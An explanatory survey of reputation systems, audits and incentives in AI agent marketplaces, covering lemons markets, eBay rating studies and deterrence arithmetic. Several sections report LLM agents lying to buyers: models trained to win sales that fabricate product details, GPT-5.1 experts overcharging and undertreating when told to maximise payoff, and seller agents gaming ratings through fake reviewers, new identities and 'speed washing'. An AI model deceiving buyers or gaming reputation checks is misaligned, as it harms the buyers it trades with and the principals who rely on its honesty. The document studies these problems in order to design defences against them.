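# Reputation systems, truthfulness audits and proper scoring in agent marketplaces

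## Agent marketplaces and why competition in them rewards false claims

In an agent marketplace, AI agents list, sell, choose or buy goods and services on behalf of people or firms, called their principals. An agent is a program, usually built around a large language model (LLM), that can post an offer or pay for one without a person approving each step. Seller agents make claims to win sales, buyer agents choose among the offers, and a platform sets the rules, shows the listings and records the outcomes.

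Some of those claims will be false. This problem is much older than AI, and economists and computer scientists have worked out several ways to make honesty pay better. Reputation systems collect feedback from past buyers and show it to future ones. In a truthfulness audit, a third party checks a claim against evidence. Under proper scoring rules, an agent's pay depends on how the probabilities it stated compare with what happened. Other methods include deposits that a seller forfeits for a false claim and checkable records of where a claim came from.

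In November 2026, Amazon added tools to AWS Marketplace, its shop for business software, that let a company give an agent a budget and decide which purchases still need a person's approval. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is building a company website and needs a sign-in service for the login page. The agent can now find a vendor, and the head of AWS Marketplace thinks it should be free to start a trial and perhaps pay for a month without approval. On OKX.AI, which the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched on 30 June 2026, agents sell as well as buy. They hire each other and settle the payments themselves. According to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026), the market builds on OKX technology that gives agents digital wallets and persistent identities. A persistent identity keeps a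 bad rating attached to the agent that received it, and without that the rating would be useless.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect such markets to link up into an economy of their own. In one of their scenarios, two personal assistants compete for the same holiday accommodation, and one gives way in return for a payment that it can spend on its user's other requests. They add that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so real-time human oversight will often be impossible. Shoppers have always had an easy defence against lying, which is to walk away from an offer that seems too good to be true. When no person sees the offers, the market's rules have to protect buyers from false claims.

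### What a buyer can check, and when

How well a false claim works depends on when, if ever, the buyer can discover that it is false. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns only afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot confirm even after the purchase. Repairs are the standard example, since a customer knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) also mentions taxi rides, where a stranger in town arrives at the hotel without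 knowing whether there was a shorter route.

A single product usually has qualities of all three kinds. A buyer can see the sign-in service's price before purchase and learn how often it fails after a few months of use. How carefully the vendor handles customer data is a credence quality, because the buyer may never find out. Business buyers therefore carry out security reviews, which rely on documents such as the SOC 2 report, an independent auditor's verdict on the vendor's safeguards. The chief executive of the compliance company Drata told Shao that one such review can cover 50 to 60 requirements, and that an agent cuts weeks of correspondence to minutes. The agent speeds up the reading, but the buyer still depends on the documents being true.

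Competition among sellers may not prevent false claims about credence qualities. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model a competitive market whose customers cannot judge the service before or after buying it, and find that no equilibrium is free of fraud.

Hidden quality can also do more damage than the sum of the individual frauds. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) makes this argument with used cars, where "lemons" are the bad ones. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, that an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and that a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is then worth more to the buyer than to the owner, so a buyer who could see the quality would pay a price that the owner would accept. But the buyer sees only the price. At a price of 1, the owners of cars better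 than 1 keep them, so the cars on sale have an average quality of one half, which is worth only three quarters to a buyer, and nobody buys. Lowering the price does not help, because the best of the remaining cars then leave the market too. At any price *p*, the average quality on offer is at most *p*/2, the buyer values it at no more than ¾*p*, and no trade takes place.

The owners in this example know more than the buyers, but they don't lie. Akerlof also applied the model to dishonesty, and counted in its cost both what cheated buyers lose and the honest business it drives out. He listed institutions that counteract these problems: guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate; and licences, which certify skill. Deposits, reputation scores and audits are recognisable versions of these institutions.

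### What a lie earns

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) simulates a market in which ten seller agents and ten buyer agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. Each item is of high or low quality, and only the seller knows which until after the sale. The platform sets the price according to the *advertised* quality, so a seller cannot undercut its rivals and can gain an advantage only by misdescribing the goods.

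| Sale | Cost to make | Price | Worth to the buyer | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, sold as high | $4 | $8 | $12 | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, sold as low | $2 | $3 | $4 | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, sold as high | $2 | $8 | $4 | $6 | −$4 |

A seller who passes off a low-quality item as high-quality earns $2 more than from an honest high-quality sale and $5 more than from an honest low-quality one. The buyer and seller together gain only $2 from the fraudulent sale, compared with $8 from an honest high-quality one. The seller's advantage from lying is even larger over a whole round, because low-quality items are cheaper to make. A seller in the simulation can spend $18 a round on production, which buys nine low-quality items or four high-quality ones, and so can earn $54 from nine fraudulent sales or $16 from four honest ones.

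Akerlof's collapse follows from the same table. If a buyer thinks that a share *h* of the listings advertised as high quality are truthful, buying one brings 4*h* − 4(1 − *h*) dollars on average, which is negative when *h* is below one half. The buyer should stop buying them even sooner, once *h* falls below five-eighths, because an item honestly sold as low quality brings a certain $1. If every seller maximizes profit, *h* is zero, sensible buyers ignore all claims of high quality, and only goods advertised as low quality still sell. Lei and colleagues derive this outcome as a benchmark for rational buyers but did not observe it. Their buyer agents had ample budgets and bought everything on offer, so any result from this simulation should be read with that in mind.

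### What happens when models train on winning

In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), El and Zou tested whether a language model drifts towards lying when its developers train it only to win customers. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write one-paragraph sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, with instructions to encourage purchases "while staying true to the provided description".

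For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 customers with different characters, each of whom commented on both pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained a model only on the pitch that the majority preferred and the reasoning that had led to it. Text feedback did the same and also trained the model to predict what each customer had thought of the two pitches. Neither method directly rewarded false claims. Afterwards, each trained model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches for misrepresentation.

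In the main result, sales rose 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose 14.0%. One of the trained models, for example, fabricated a detail about a watch case, advertising a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description never mentions.

The two headline numbers are weaker than they look, though. The 6.3% sales gain means that Llama, after rejection fine-tuning, won 56.3% of head-to-head comparisons, where an even match would give 50%. Misrepresentation rose by only 5.7% in that model. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation comes from Llama trained with text feedback, which had a win rate of 55.9%. That rise is relative, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. In two of the three GPT-4o checks, the flagged share was exactly the same before and after training. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57.1% under one method and 39.6% under the other, from a base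 below 1%, but its win rate hardly moved.

El and Zou got stronger evidence when they repeated the experiment with customers described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by a short biography. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after training with text feedback, with an increase in each of the three checks, and the trained model won 57.1% of its comparisons. Misrepresentation rose on average for both models, both training methods and both audiences. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly credible, but its size is very uncertain, at least for models this small. El and Zou also ran parallel tests with campaign speeches and social media posts. With the biographical audience, the results were mostly similar, although Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training.

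We can evidently learn something about real customers' tastes from simulated ones. El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), very close to the simulated figure. El and Zou add that in a market where agents buy from agents, a simulated customer is no longer a stand-in, since the real customer is a model too. That is partly right, but a buyer agent that can read a vendor's documents and start a free trial has more information than a chatbot playing a customer and choosing between two paragraphs.

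The larger gap is that the experiment ends once the customer chooses. No product arrives, so no customer discovers that the case isn't silicone, sends it back or leaves a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the problem. Their setting is best read as a market with no penalty for lying, so it cannot show how the same models would behave if lying were penalised.

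### When a lie stops paying

How high must the price be? Let *g* be what the seller gains by lying instead of selling honestly, *p* the chance that someone detects the lie, and *L* the loss that the seller then suffers. A lie does not pay when the chance of detection times the resulting loss is at least the gain:

*p* × *L* ≥ *g*

With the payoffs above, a seller that could have delivered high quality gains $2 by cheating. If detection costs the seller $8, the forfeitable deposit in Lei and colleagues' experiment, deterring cheating requires at least a one in four chance of detection. If detection costs $2, every lie must be detected.

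The gain from lying depends on what else the seller could have done. A seller that has only low-quality goods gains $5 from the lie, and with the same $8 at stake the required chance of detection rises from one in four to five in eight. For the seller with $18 to spend, who compares a whole round of cheap fakes with a whole round of honest goods, the required chance is a little over one half. A penalty that deters a seller able to supply high-quality goods may therefore fail to deter one that can't. The condition also assumes that the seller weighs expected profit and has a fair idea of *p*, which is often not true of people. An agent optimised for profit may come closer, which makes the arithmetic more relevant to agent marketplaces and leaves less room for error in setting the penalty.

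Mechanisms differ in how they affect the two factors of the expected loss, *p* × *L*. With ratings, *p* is the chance that a buyer notices the lie and reports it, and *L* is the future business the seller loses through a lower reputation score. A deposit attached to a claim fixes *L* in advance and lets the platform collect it, but somebody still has to challenge the claim. Audits raise *p*, even for credence qualities, where buyers' own feedback leaves it so close to zero that no penalty is large enough to compensate. Under a scoring rule, the seller states a probability instead of a flat promise. Once the outcome is known, the seller's loss *L* is larger the more it exaggerated. Provenance is a checkable record of who made a claim, what data they used, and whether anyone altered it. It imposes no loss itself, but it makes each check cheaper, so the same spending on checks yields a higher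 *p*.

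## How ratings discipline sellers

A rating deters a lie only if it changes what later buyers do. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes a system in which the buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after each completed auction. eBay subtracted the number of users who had rated a seller negatively from the number who had rated the seller positively, and showed the result on all of that seller's listings, where bidders saw it before they bid. If bidders offered less to sellers with low scores, a lie reduced the seller's profit on later sales.

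After a sale, the buyer's feedback goes into the seller's score, which the marketplace displays to later buyers. The score affects demand and therefore the seller's profit. This process can fail at any step. About half of eBay's buyers left feedback, even though doing so takes effort and mostly helps strangers.

### Why future sales can make honesty pay

The seller from the previous section who can supply high-quality goods earns $4 from an honest sale or $6 from a fraudulent one. The discount factor, *d*, is what a dollar earned at the next sale is worth now. It is below 1 because money received later is worth less and the next sale may never happen. The chance that a lie permanently ends the seller's trade is *q*.

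A seller who is always honest expects 4 + 4*d* + 4*d*² + …, which adds up to 4/(1 − *d*). One who always lies earns $6 each time but survives to the next sale only with probability 1 − *q*, and so expects 6/(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)). Honesty pays when the first amount is at least as large as the second:

4(1 − *d* + *dq*) ≥ 6(1 − *d*), or *q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/(2*d*)

At *d* = 0.9, the threshold is about 5.6%. The threshold is the same for a single lie, which gains the seller $2 and puts at risk all later honest profit, worth $36 today (2/36 ≈ 5.6%). This is the deterrence condition with the seller's future business as the loss.

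The required chance of detection depends heavily on how much future business the seller can expect. At *d* = 0.5 it is 50%, and below *d* = ⅓ even certain detection is not enough. A seller with only low-quality goods has less future profit to lose, since it earns $1 from an honest sale and gains $5 from a lie. At *d* = 0.9 its threshold is 56%, ten times as high. A seller agent whose principal plans to shut it down after the next sale has no future profit to lose.

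The calculation also assumes that the seller cannot return under a new name or buy itself good ratings, and that an exposed lie ends its trade. A bad rating usually does much less damage. If exposure costs the seller only a tenth of its future profit, the required chance of exposure at *d* = 0.9 rises from 5.6% to 56%. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how far one bad rating lowers the score.

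### Turning ratings into a score

The simplest score is the plain mean, here the share of ratings that are good. Its weakness is that one good rating out of one gives a perfect 100%, which puts a beginner ahead of a seller with 99 good ratings out of 100. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, avoid this by treating the score as an estimate of the chance that the next transaction will go well:

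score = (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2)

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. It initially treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with each rating. A new seller's score is 0.5. It rises to 0.667 after one good rating, and is 0.8 after seven good ratings and one bad one.

The same caution makes a long record hard to damage. After 100 good ratings the score is 101/102, or 0.990, and one bad rating lowers it to 101/103, or 0.981. Four bad ratings in a row would leave it above 0.95. If only half of the cheated buyers leave a rating, the seller could tell about eight lies and stay above that level.

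Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor, which shrinks the weight of every old rating each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the latest rating has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81.

| Score | New seller | After 100 good ratings | After one bad rating | After 20 more good ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | none | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
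| Beta | 0.500 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Beta, forgetting factor 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.917 | 0.833 | 0.907 |

Forgetting makes the drop almost nine times as large, but it also lets the score recover quickly and caps it at 0.917, however long a seller stays honest. A platform therefore has to choose between a larger penalty and a longer-lasting one.

Ratings from small sales raise a similar problem. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. Weighting each rating by the value of the transaction would make such a fraud more expensive to prepare.

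Another approach is to give more weight to some raters than to others. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed one such system for file-sharing networks, where malicious users passed off fake files as real ones. Each user *j* divides one unit of trust among the others according to its own good and bad downloads, and *c<sub>jk</sub>* is the share that goes to user *k*. The overall trust in *k* is then

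*t<sub>k</sub>* = (1 − *a*)(*c*<sub>1*k*</sub>*t*<sub>1</sub> + … + *c<sub>nk</sub>t<sub>n</sub>*) + *a p<sub>k</sub>*

Each user's opinion therefore counts in proportion to how much that user is trusted. Because each user's trust score depends on everyone else's, a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change. The last term reserves a share *a* of the trust for a few users known in advance to be reliable, so that a group of cheats who trust only each other cannot keep all the trust they receive.

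In simulations where cheats had not planned to work together, fake files fell to around 10% of downloads, even when cheats made up most of the network, and most of those fakes were honest users' mistakes. But the method assumes that people who supply good files also give honest ratings. In a shop, most raters never sell anything, so the platform needs another way to judge how far to trust them.

Kamvar and colleagues also found a side effect that matters for buyer agents. When every user downloaded from the most trusted source available, one user came to supply almost everything. All 20 users were honest, and early luck determined which one dominated, so it was a different user in each run. Choosing sources at random, in proportion to their trust, spread the load and worked just as well against fakes. They also reserved a 10% chance of choosing a user with no trust yet, since new users might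 otherwise never have been able to earn any.

### What happened on eBay

Resnick and colleagues measured the value of a good score with their co-author John Swanson, an established dealer in vintage postcards who had a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. Swanson prepared matched pairs of postcard lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which to sell through one of seven new accounts. Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay the established account 8.1% more.

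The estimate is imprecise: its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% less to 19% more. Part of the premium may also reflect buyers' personal experience with Swanson, since his earlier customers bid more often on his own listings than on those of the new accounts.

Losing an 8.1% premium is a much smaller penalty than the total loss of trade in the derivation above. On an $8 item, the premium is worth about 60 cents. A seller that lost it on every later sale would lose $5.40 at *d* = 0.9, so a lie that gained $2 would stop being profitable only if the chance of losing the premium were at least 37%.

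A second experiment compared new accounts with and without complaints. The researchers created the complaints by buying from three of the accounts and leaving one or two negative ratings saying that the goods were not as described. Over 35 further pairs of lots, the accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and the clean ones 16, and prices did not differ measurably. The sample is small, and the complaints came from accounts with no history, which may have looked suspicious. Resnick and colleagues think most buyers never saw the complaints, because eBay showed only the net score on the listing and buyers had to click to find the negative ratings.

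Those buyers missed useful information. In earlier eBay data, new sellers with one blemish later had trouble in 2.5% of sales, compared with 0.7% for new sellers with none. Among sellers with at least 500 positive ratings, a single blemish had no detectable link to later trouble. The tiny drop in the Beta score after a long clean record is therefore a reasonable forecast for a seller whose habits stay the same, but it does little to deter a seller that chooses when to lie.

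Complaints seem to hurt established sellers. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found that after the first negative rating, a seller's weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and did much less damage. Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. The derivation predicts this when *d* falls towards zero, since a seller that plans to quit can exploit its good reputation before it leaves. But bad ratings could also drive sellers out, or a struggling business could become careless before it closes.

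### Why ratings drift upwards

Scores also lose information when buyers stop giving bad ones. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied an online labour market where the share of contracts with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Better work could explain some of the rise, so they also measured satisfaction from the text of reviews, which was less likely to drift. They trained a model on early reviews to predict stars from text, then applied it to later reviews. By this measure, more than half of the rise was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

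The platform also asked employers for a private rating that workers would never see. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. Filippas and colleagues argue that employers dislike harming a worker's prospects, and that this reluctance reinforces itself. Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating hurts a worker's prospects, so fewer employers are willing to give one. When the platform began to publish the private ratings as averages over several employers, which largely hid who had given which rating, those ratings started rising too. That rise is easier to explain by employers' reluctance to hurt workers than by fear of retaliation.

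Inflated ratings can still be useful to buyers who know how to read them. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions buyers could identify a seller's type with more than 95% likelihood, despite the bias in ratings. That result applies to sellers with a fixed type, good or bad, and it is harder for buyers to learn about a seller agent that changes its conduct when doing so becomes profitable.

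Buyer agents might inflate ratings less than people do, particularly if the platform asks them for facts, such as whether the goods matched the listing, instead of stars. But the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that they would act on what they learn.

### When the buyers and sellers are language models

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on both sides of a market for expert services. Four experts competed for four consumers over 16 rounds. Each consumer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the experts knew which. A major treatment cost the expert $6 and solved either problem, while a minor treatment cost $2 and solved only a small problem. A solved problem was worth $10 to the consumer. Consumers who stayed out of the market received $1.60.

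An expert could cheat by giving a minor treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), by giving a major treatment that the consumer did not need, or by charging the major price for a minor treatment (overcharging). In half of the conditions, the experts' labels changed every round, so consumers could not recognise them. In the other half, the labels stayed the same, so a consumer could avoid an expert who had cheated it. Consumers did not share ratings, so the experiment tests whether buyers punish sellers they know, without the scores that a platform would compute and display.

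Erlei and Meub also varied the experts' instructions. Some experts received no objective, while others had to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer, or maximise the two sides' joint payoff. The table compares these experts with the human subjects Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter studied in nearly the same game.

| Experts | Undertreatment, anonymous | Undertreatment, identifiable | Overcharging, anonymous | Overcharging, identifiable |
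|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 64% | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1, joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 7% | 7% |

The experts' instructions mattered far more than reputation did. When experts were given no objective, those whom consumers could identify undertreated somewhat less than anonymous experts but overcharged in every completed trade that allowed it. Plans to overcharge were slightly less common when experts whom nobody chose are also counted. The four consumers together earned $184 over the 16 rounds, up from $103 with anonymous experts. With self-interested experts, making them identifiable reduced consumers' earnings from $160 to $55, which was less than the $102 they would have had if they had stayed out of the market.

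Consumers who lost money kept coming back because they looked mainly at the price. An undertreated consumer could tell from its payoff that the treatment had failed, but consumers did not use this information to punish the expert.

Low prices also left little reward for honesty. Consumers paid the identifiable, self-interested experts $4.11 on average. Honest treatment cost an average of $4, since half of the problems were big, so the profit was 11 cents per customer. Undertreating one customer with a big problem saved $4, while serving that customer honestly for the other 15 rounds would have earned about $1.60, so even certain dismissal would not have deterred the fraud. Resnick and colleagues point out more generally that if a good reputation is costly to maintain, it must earn back at least that cost in higher prices. Buyer agents that always choose the lowest price will not pay those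 higher prices.

The fixed number of rounds also discourages honesty. In round 16 an expert has no future business to protect, so consumers should expect fraud whatever it has done before. Good conduct in round 15 then earns nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Erlei and Meub derive the prediction that reputation should make no difference among purely self-interested players. A market with no known end, or one with public ratings, could give better results. Fair-minded instructions nearly eliminated undertreatment, but they left experts with little or no profit, and experts told to maximise the joint payoff lost money. A seller's principal, who writes the instructions, therefore has little reason to choose fair-minded ones.

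### One score for several skills

Even an accurate score can mislead a buyer if the seller earned it on a different kind of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of two software agents. One has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, confirmed by automated tests. The other has completed only 50 debugging tasks, with an 88% success rate, but has also done 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate, which human experts reviewed. A client needs a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million.

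If the platform pools all kinds of task into one Beta score, the debugger scores 0.92 and the second agent 0.86. If it counts only security audits, the second agent scores 0.83 and the debugger, which has none on record, gets the 0.5 given to beginners. Chishti and colleagues therefore propose a separate "reputation card" for each kind of task.

Separate cards are not enough. Suppose the debugger passes ten security audits that only an automated scanner has checked. Its security score rises to 0.92, which puts it ahead again. The cards Chishti and colleagues propose therefore also record how each result was verified, and an expert's review counts for more than a scan. Chishti and colleagues have not tested the design or settled how to measure the strength of a check.

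Splitting an agent's record by type of work leaves fewer ratings behind each score, which makes the scores less certain. Even an agent with a long history starts without a score when it takes up a new kind of work. If buyers need about 25 transactions to judge a seller, as in Hui and colleagues' model, an agent that offers ten services needs about 250, or 25 for each service.

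## How seller agents manipulate ratings and identities

Ratings deter a seller from lying only if it has future sales to lose, keeps its name and cannot write its own reviews. The table lists the main ways a profit-seeking agent can get around these conditions.

| Attack | What ratings assume | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Final-round cheating | The seller still has future sales to lose | A record the seller can sell, or a deposit |
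| Trust built on small sales | Honesty on small sales predicts honesty on large ones | Ratings weighted by value, a limit on money at risk |
| Re-entry | A bad record stays with the seller | Entry fees, identities tied to the principal |
| Sybil praise | Ratings come from independent customers | Feedback tied to payment, caps per reviewer |
| Attacks on rivals | Raters gain nothing from a low score | Medians, feedback tied to payment |

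### The last sale and the largest sale

A seller making its last sale has no future business to protect, but its good name may still be worth money to someone else. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which sellers can sell their names when they leave. If a clean account sells for at least $2 more than one exposed for lying, a final lie that gains $2 is no longer profitable, provided the lie is exposed before the account is sold. But selling accounts also lets a dishonest seller buy a good record that someone else earned.

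Deterrence also fails when one sale is much larger than the rest. At a discount factor of 0.9, a seller of high-quality goods has $36 of future profit to lose, and a lie gains it a quarter of the price. If the margins stay the same, lying about an item priced above $144 pays even if the buyer is certain to expose the lie and nobody ever buys from the seller again. A seller with only low-quality goods has $9 of future profit to lose and gains five-eighths of the price, so lying pays above about $14.

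A seller can make a profit while preparing such a fraud. Eighteen honest sales of low-quality goods earn $18 and raise a new account's Beta score to 0.95. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) describe an automated version called "speed washing", in which an agent builds a record within hours through many small transactions, then exploits it in one valuable deal. They do not measure how often this happens.

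### A new name after every lie

Re-entry means abandoning a damaged identity and returning under a new one. Suppose buyers detect every lie and never buy from that name again. If new names are free, a seller can lie, drop the name and return for the next sale with a clean record. It earns $6 a round this way, while an honest seller earns $4, so ratings don't deter lying even with perfect detection.

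If a new identity costs *F*, the liar earns 6 − *F* a round, and honesty pays only if *F* is at least about $2. The exact threshold is 2/*d*, or $2.22 at *d* = 0.9, because the seller gains from the lie now and pays for the new identity at the next sale. A seller with only low-quality goods gains $5 from each lie, so its threshold is $5.56.

Worse terms for newcomers can replace a fee, but only if they are bad enough. Resnick and colleagues measured a newcomer's discount on eBay of about 60 cents on an $8 item. At that discount, a liar that made every sale under a new name would still earn $5.40 a sale. Extending the discount over more sales would make no difference, because this seller makes only one sale under each name.

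Friedman and Resnick proved that easy name changes unavoidably put newcomers at a disadvantage. In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two cheats earn nothing, but when a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before. If names are permanent, the community can refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round, so members do not gain by cheating. This fails when names can be changed freely, because a cheat can return under a new name and look exactly like an honest newcomer.

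To deter cheating, a community must make established members who start again under a new identity lose at least as much as they gain by cheating, and real newcomers have to bear the same loss. Friedman and Resnick describe an arrangement they call paying dues, in which newcomers cooperate with established members, who may cheat them in return. The community could instead trust newcomers and have everyone stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then one mistake or one vandal would end all cooperation.

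When the community is large and members occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than dues. If a share *α* of members leaves each round, dues lower the average payoff from 1 to 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), a loss of about 5% if a tenth leave and 11% if a fifth do. In the running example, buyers would have to pay a newcomer $2.22 less for its first $8 item, so an honest newcomer would earn $1.78 on that sale instead of $4. That loss matters little to a seller with hundreds of sales ahead, but a seller with a single item would lose more than half its earnings.

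A marketplace can charge the dues openly as an entry fee. Friedman and Resnick point out that the fee need not waste anything, since it only transfers money, but that it can exclude honest people. In one of their examples, a lifetime in the community is worth about 10 to each member, cheating once gains 1, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. Deterring the rich therefore takes a fee of 100, but no poor member would pay more than 10. A marketplace that serves both large companies and one-person businesses faces the same difficulty.

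### What happened on an open agent registry

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where ratings cost almost nothing to produce. The market uses ERC-8004, a public standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly without a central operator. Each agent gets a numbered identity, which its owner can transfer and which can link to a file describing the agent's services. A separate reputation registry records each rating with the agent's number, the reviewer's account, a value and two free-text labels.

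The standard sets no scale for the values reviewers enter. Some enter scores out of 5, others out of 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. Readers must turn these values into a score themselves, although the standard supplies a function that returns their plain mean. The standard forbids an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, but the owner can get around this by opening another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they bought anything.

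The study covers three blockchains from the registry's launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
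| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's mean to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that the first 10,000 identities on Ethereum appeared within eight hours and belonged to 394 accounts, one of which held 779. Some platforms register identities in bulk to pass on to their users, but an owner with hundreds of spare identities can also immediately replace one with a bad reputation. A seller may be able to escape bad ratings without a new identity by moving to another blockchain, because each blockchain keeps its own ratings. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB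 Smart Chain and Base, Xiong and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two scores.

Reviewers without proof of purchase may still have bought something, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent a payment in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, by the method that agents commonly use. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The check counted payments to anyone, so it could include reviewers who never paid the seller they rated, but it would miss customers who paid by another method or from a different account.

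### How shared funding exposed reviewers, and whom it could wrongly accuse

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to imitate independent opinion. Xiong and colleagues looked for such attacks by tracing reviewers' funding, since a new blockchain account usually needs a little money for transaction fees before it can do anything. They identified the account that first funded each reviewer, then the account that first funded that one, and so on. Reviewers whose funding led back to the same source counted as coordinated, even if they were active on different blockchains. The researchers ignored funding from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

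However, strangers can share a funder. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of customers from one ordinary account, and a wallet provider may put the first few cents into each wallet. Tracing the money back through several steps makes such accidental links more likely. The rule can also miss real coordination, such as when an operator funds each account from a different source. On Base, the funding rule alone would have missed 80 accounts that one operator funded through a smart contract. Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction.

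Reviewers' later behavior is often better evidence of manipulation. On Ethereum, nine accounts with one funder wrote 90 ratings for just three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100, which looks very much like bought praise. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all the ratings there, and most of them were exactly 70. These accounts were clearly automated, but 70 is an oddly low score if they were meant to praise the agents.

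The effect on scores also varied by blockchain. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, and by about 16 points for agents that offered a service. They lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base. Some of the flagged accounts may belong to automated testing services or to people who hoped to be rewarded for activity. Liu found that one account wrote 65.8% of the ratings in the Ethereum dataset, but warns that such concentration does not establish malice. The flagged shares are therefore good evidence that most of these ratings are not independent opinions, but weaker evidence that sellers bought them.

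### What it costs to move a score

Even if every rating must lie between 0 and a maximum *v*<sub>max</sub>, a seller can lift its mean by adding top ratings. An agent with *n* ratings and a mean of *m* reaches a target *t* after

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(*v*<sub>max</sub> − *t*)

top ratings, rounded up. With 10 ratings averaging 80, a maximum of 100 and a target of 90, *k* is 10 × 10/10 = 10. Ten extra scores of 100 bring the total to 1,800 over 20 ratings, which is a mean of 90. At the median prices above, they cost 2.7 cents on Base and 55 cents on Ethereum.

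Most agents have so few ratings that the attack is even cheaper. Xiong and colleagues counted an agent as trusted at a score of 90, and found that the median agent on each blockchain could reach it with a single top rating. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. On Base, the median agent with a traceable payment had received 70 cents in total, which was 259 times the cost of the attack.

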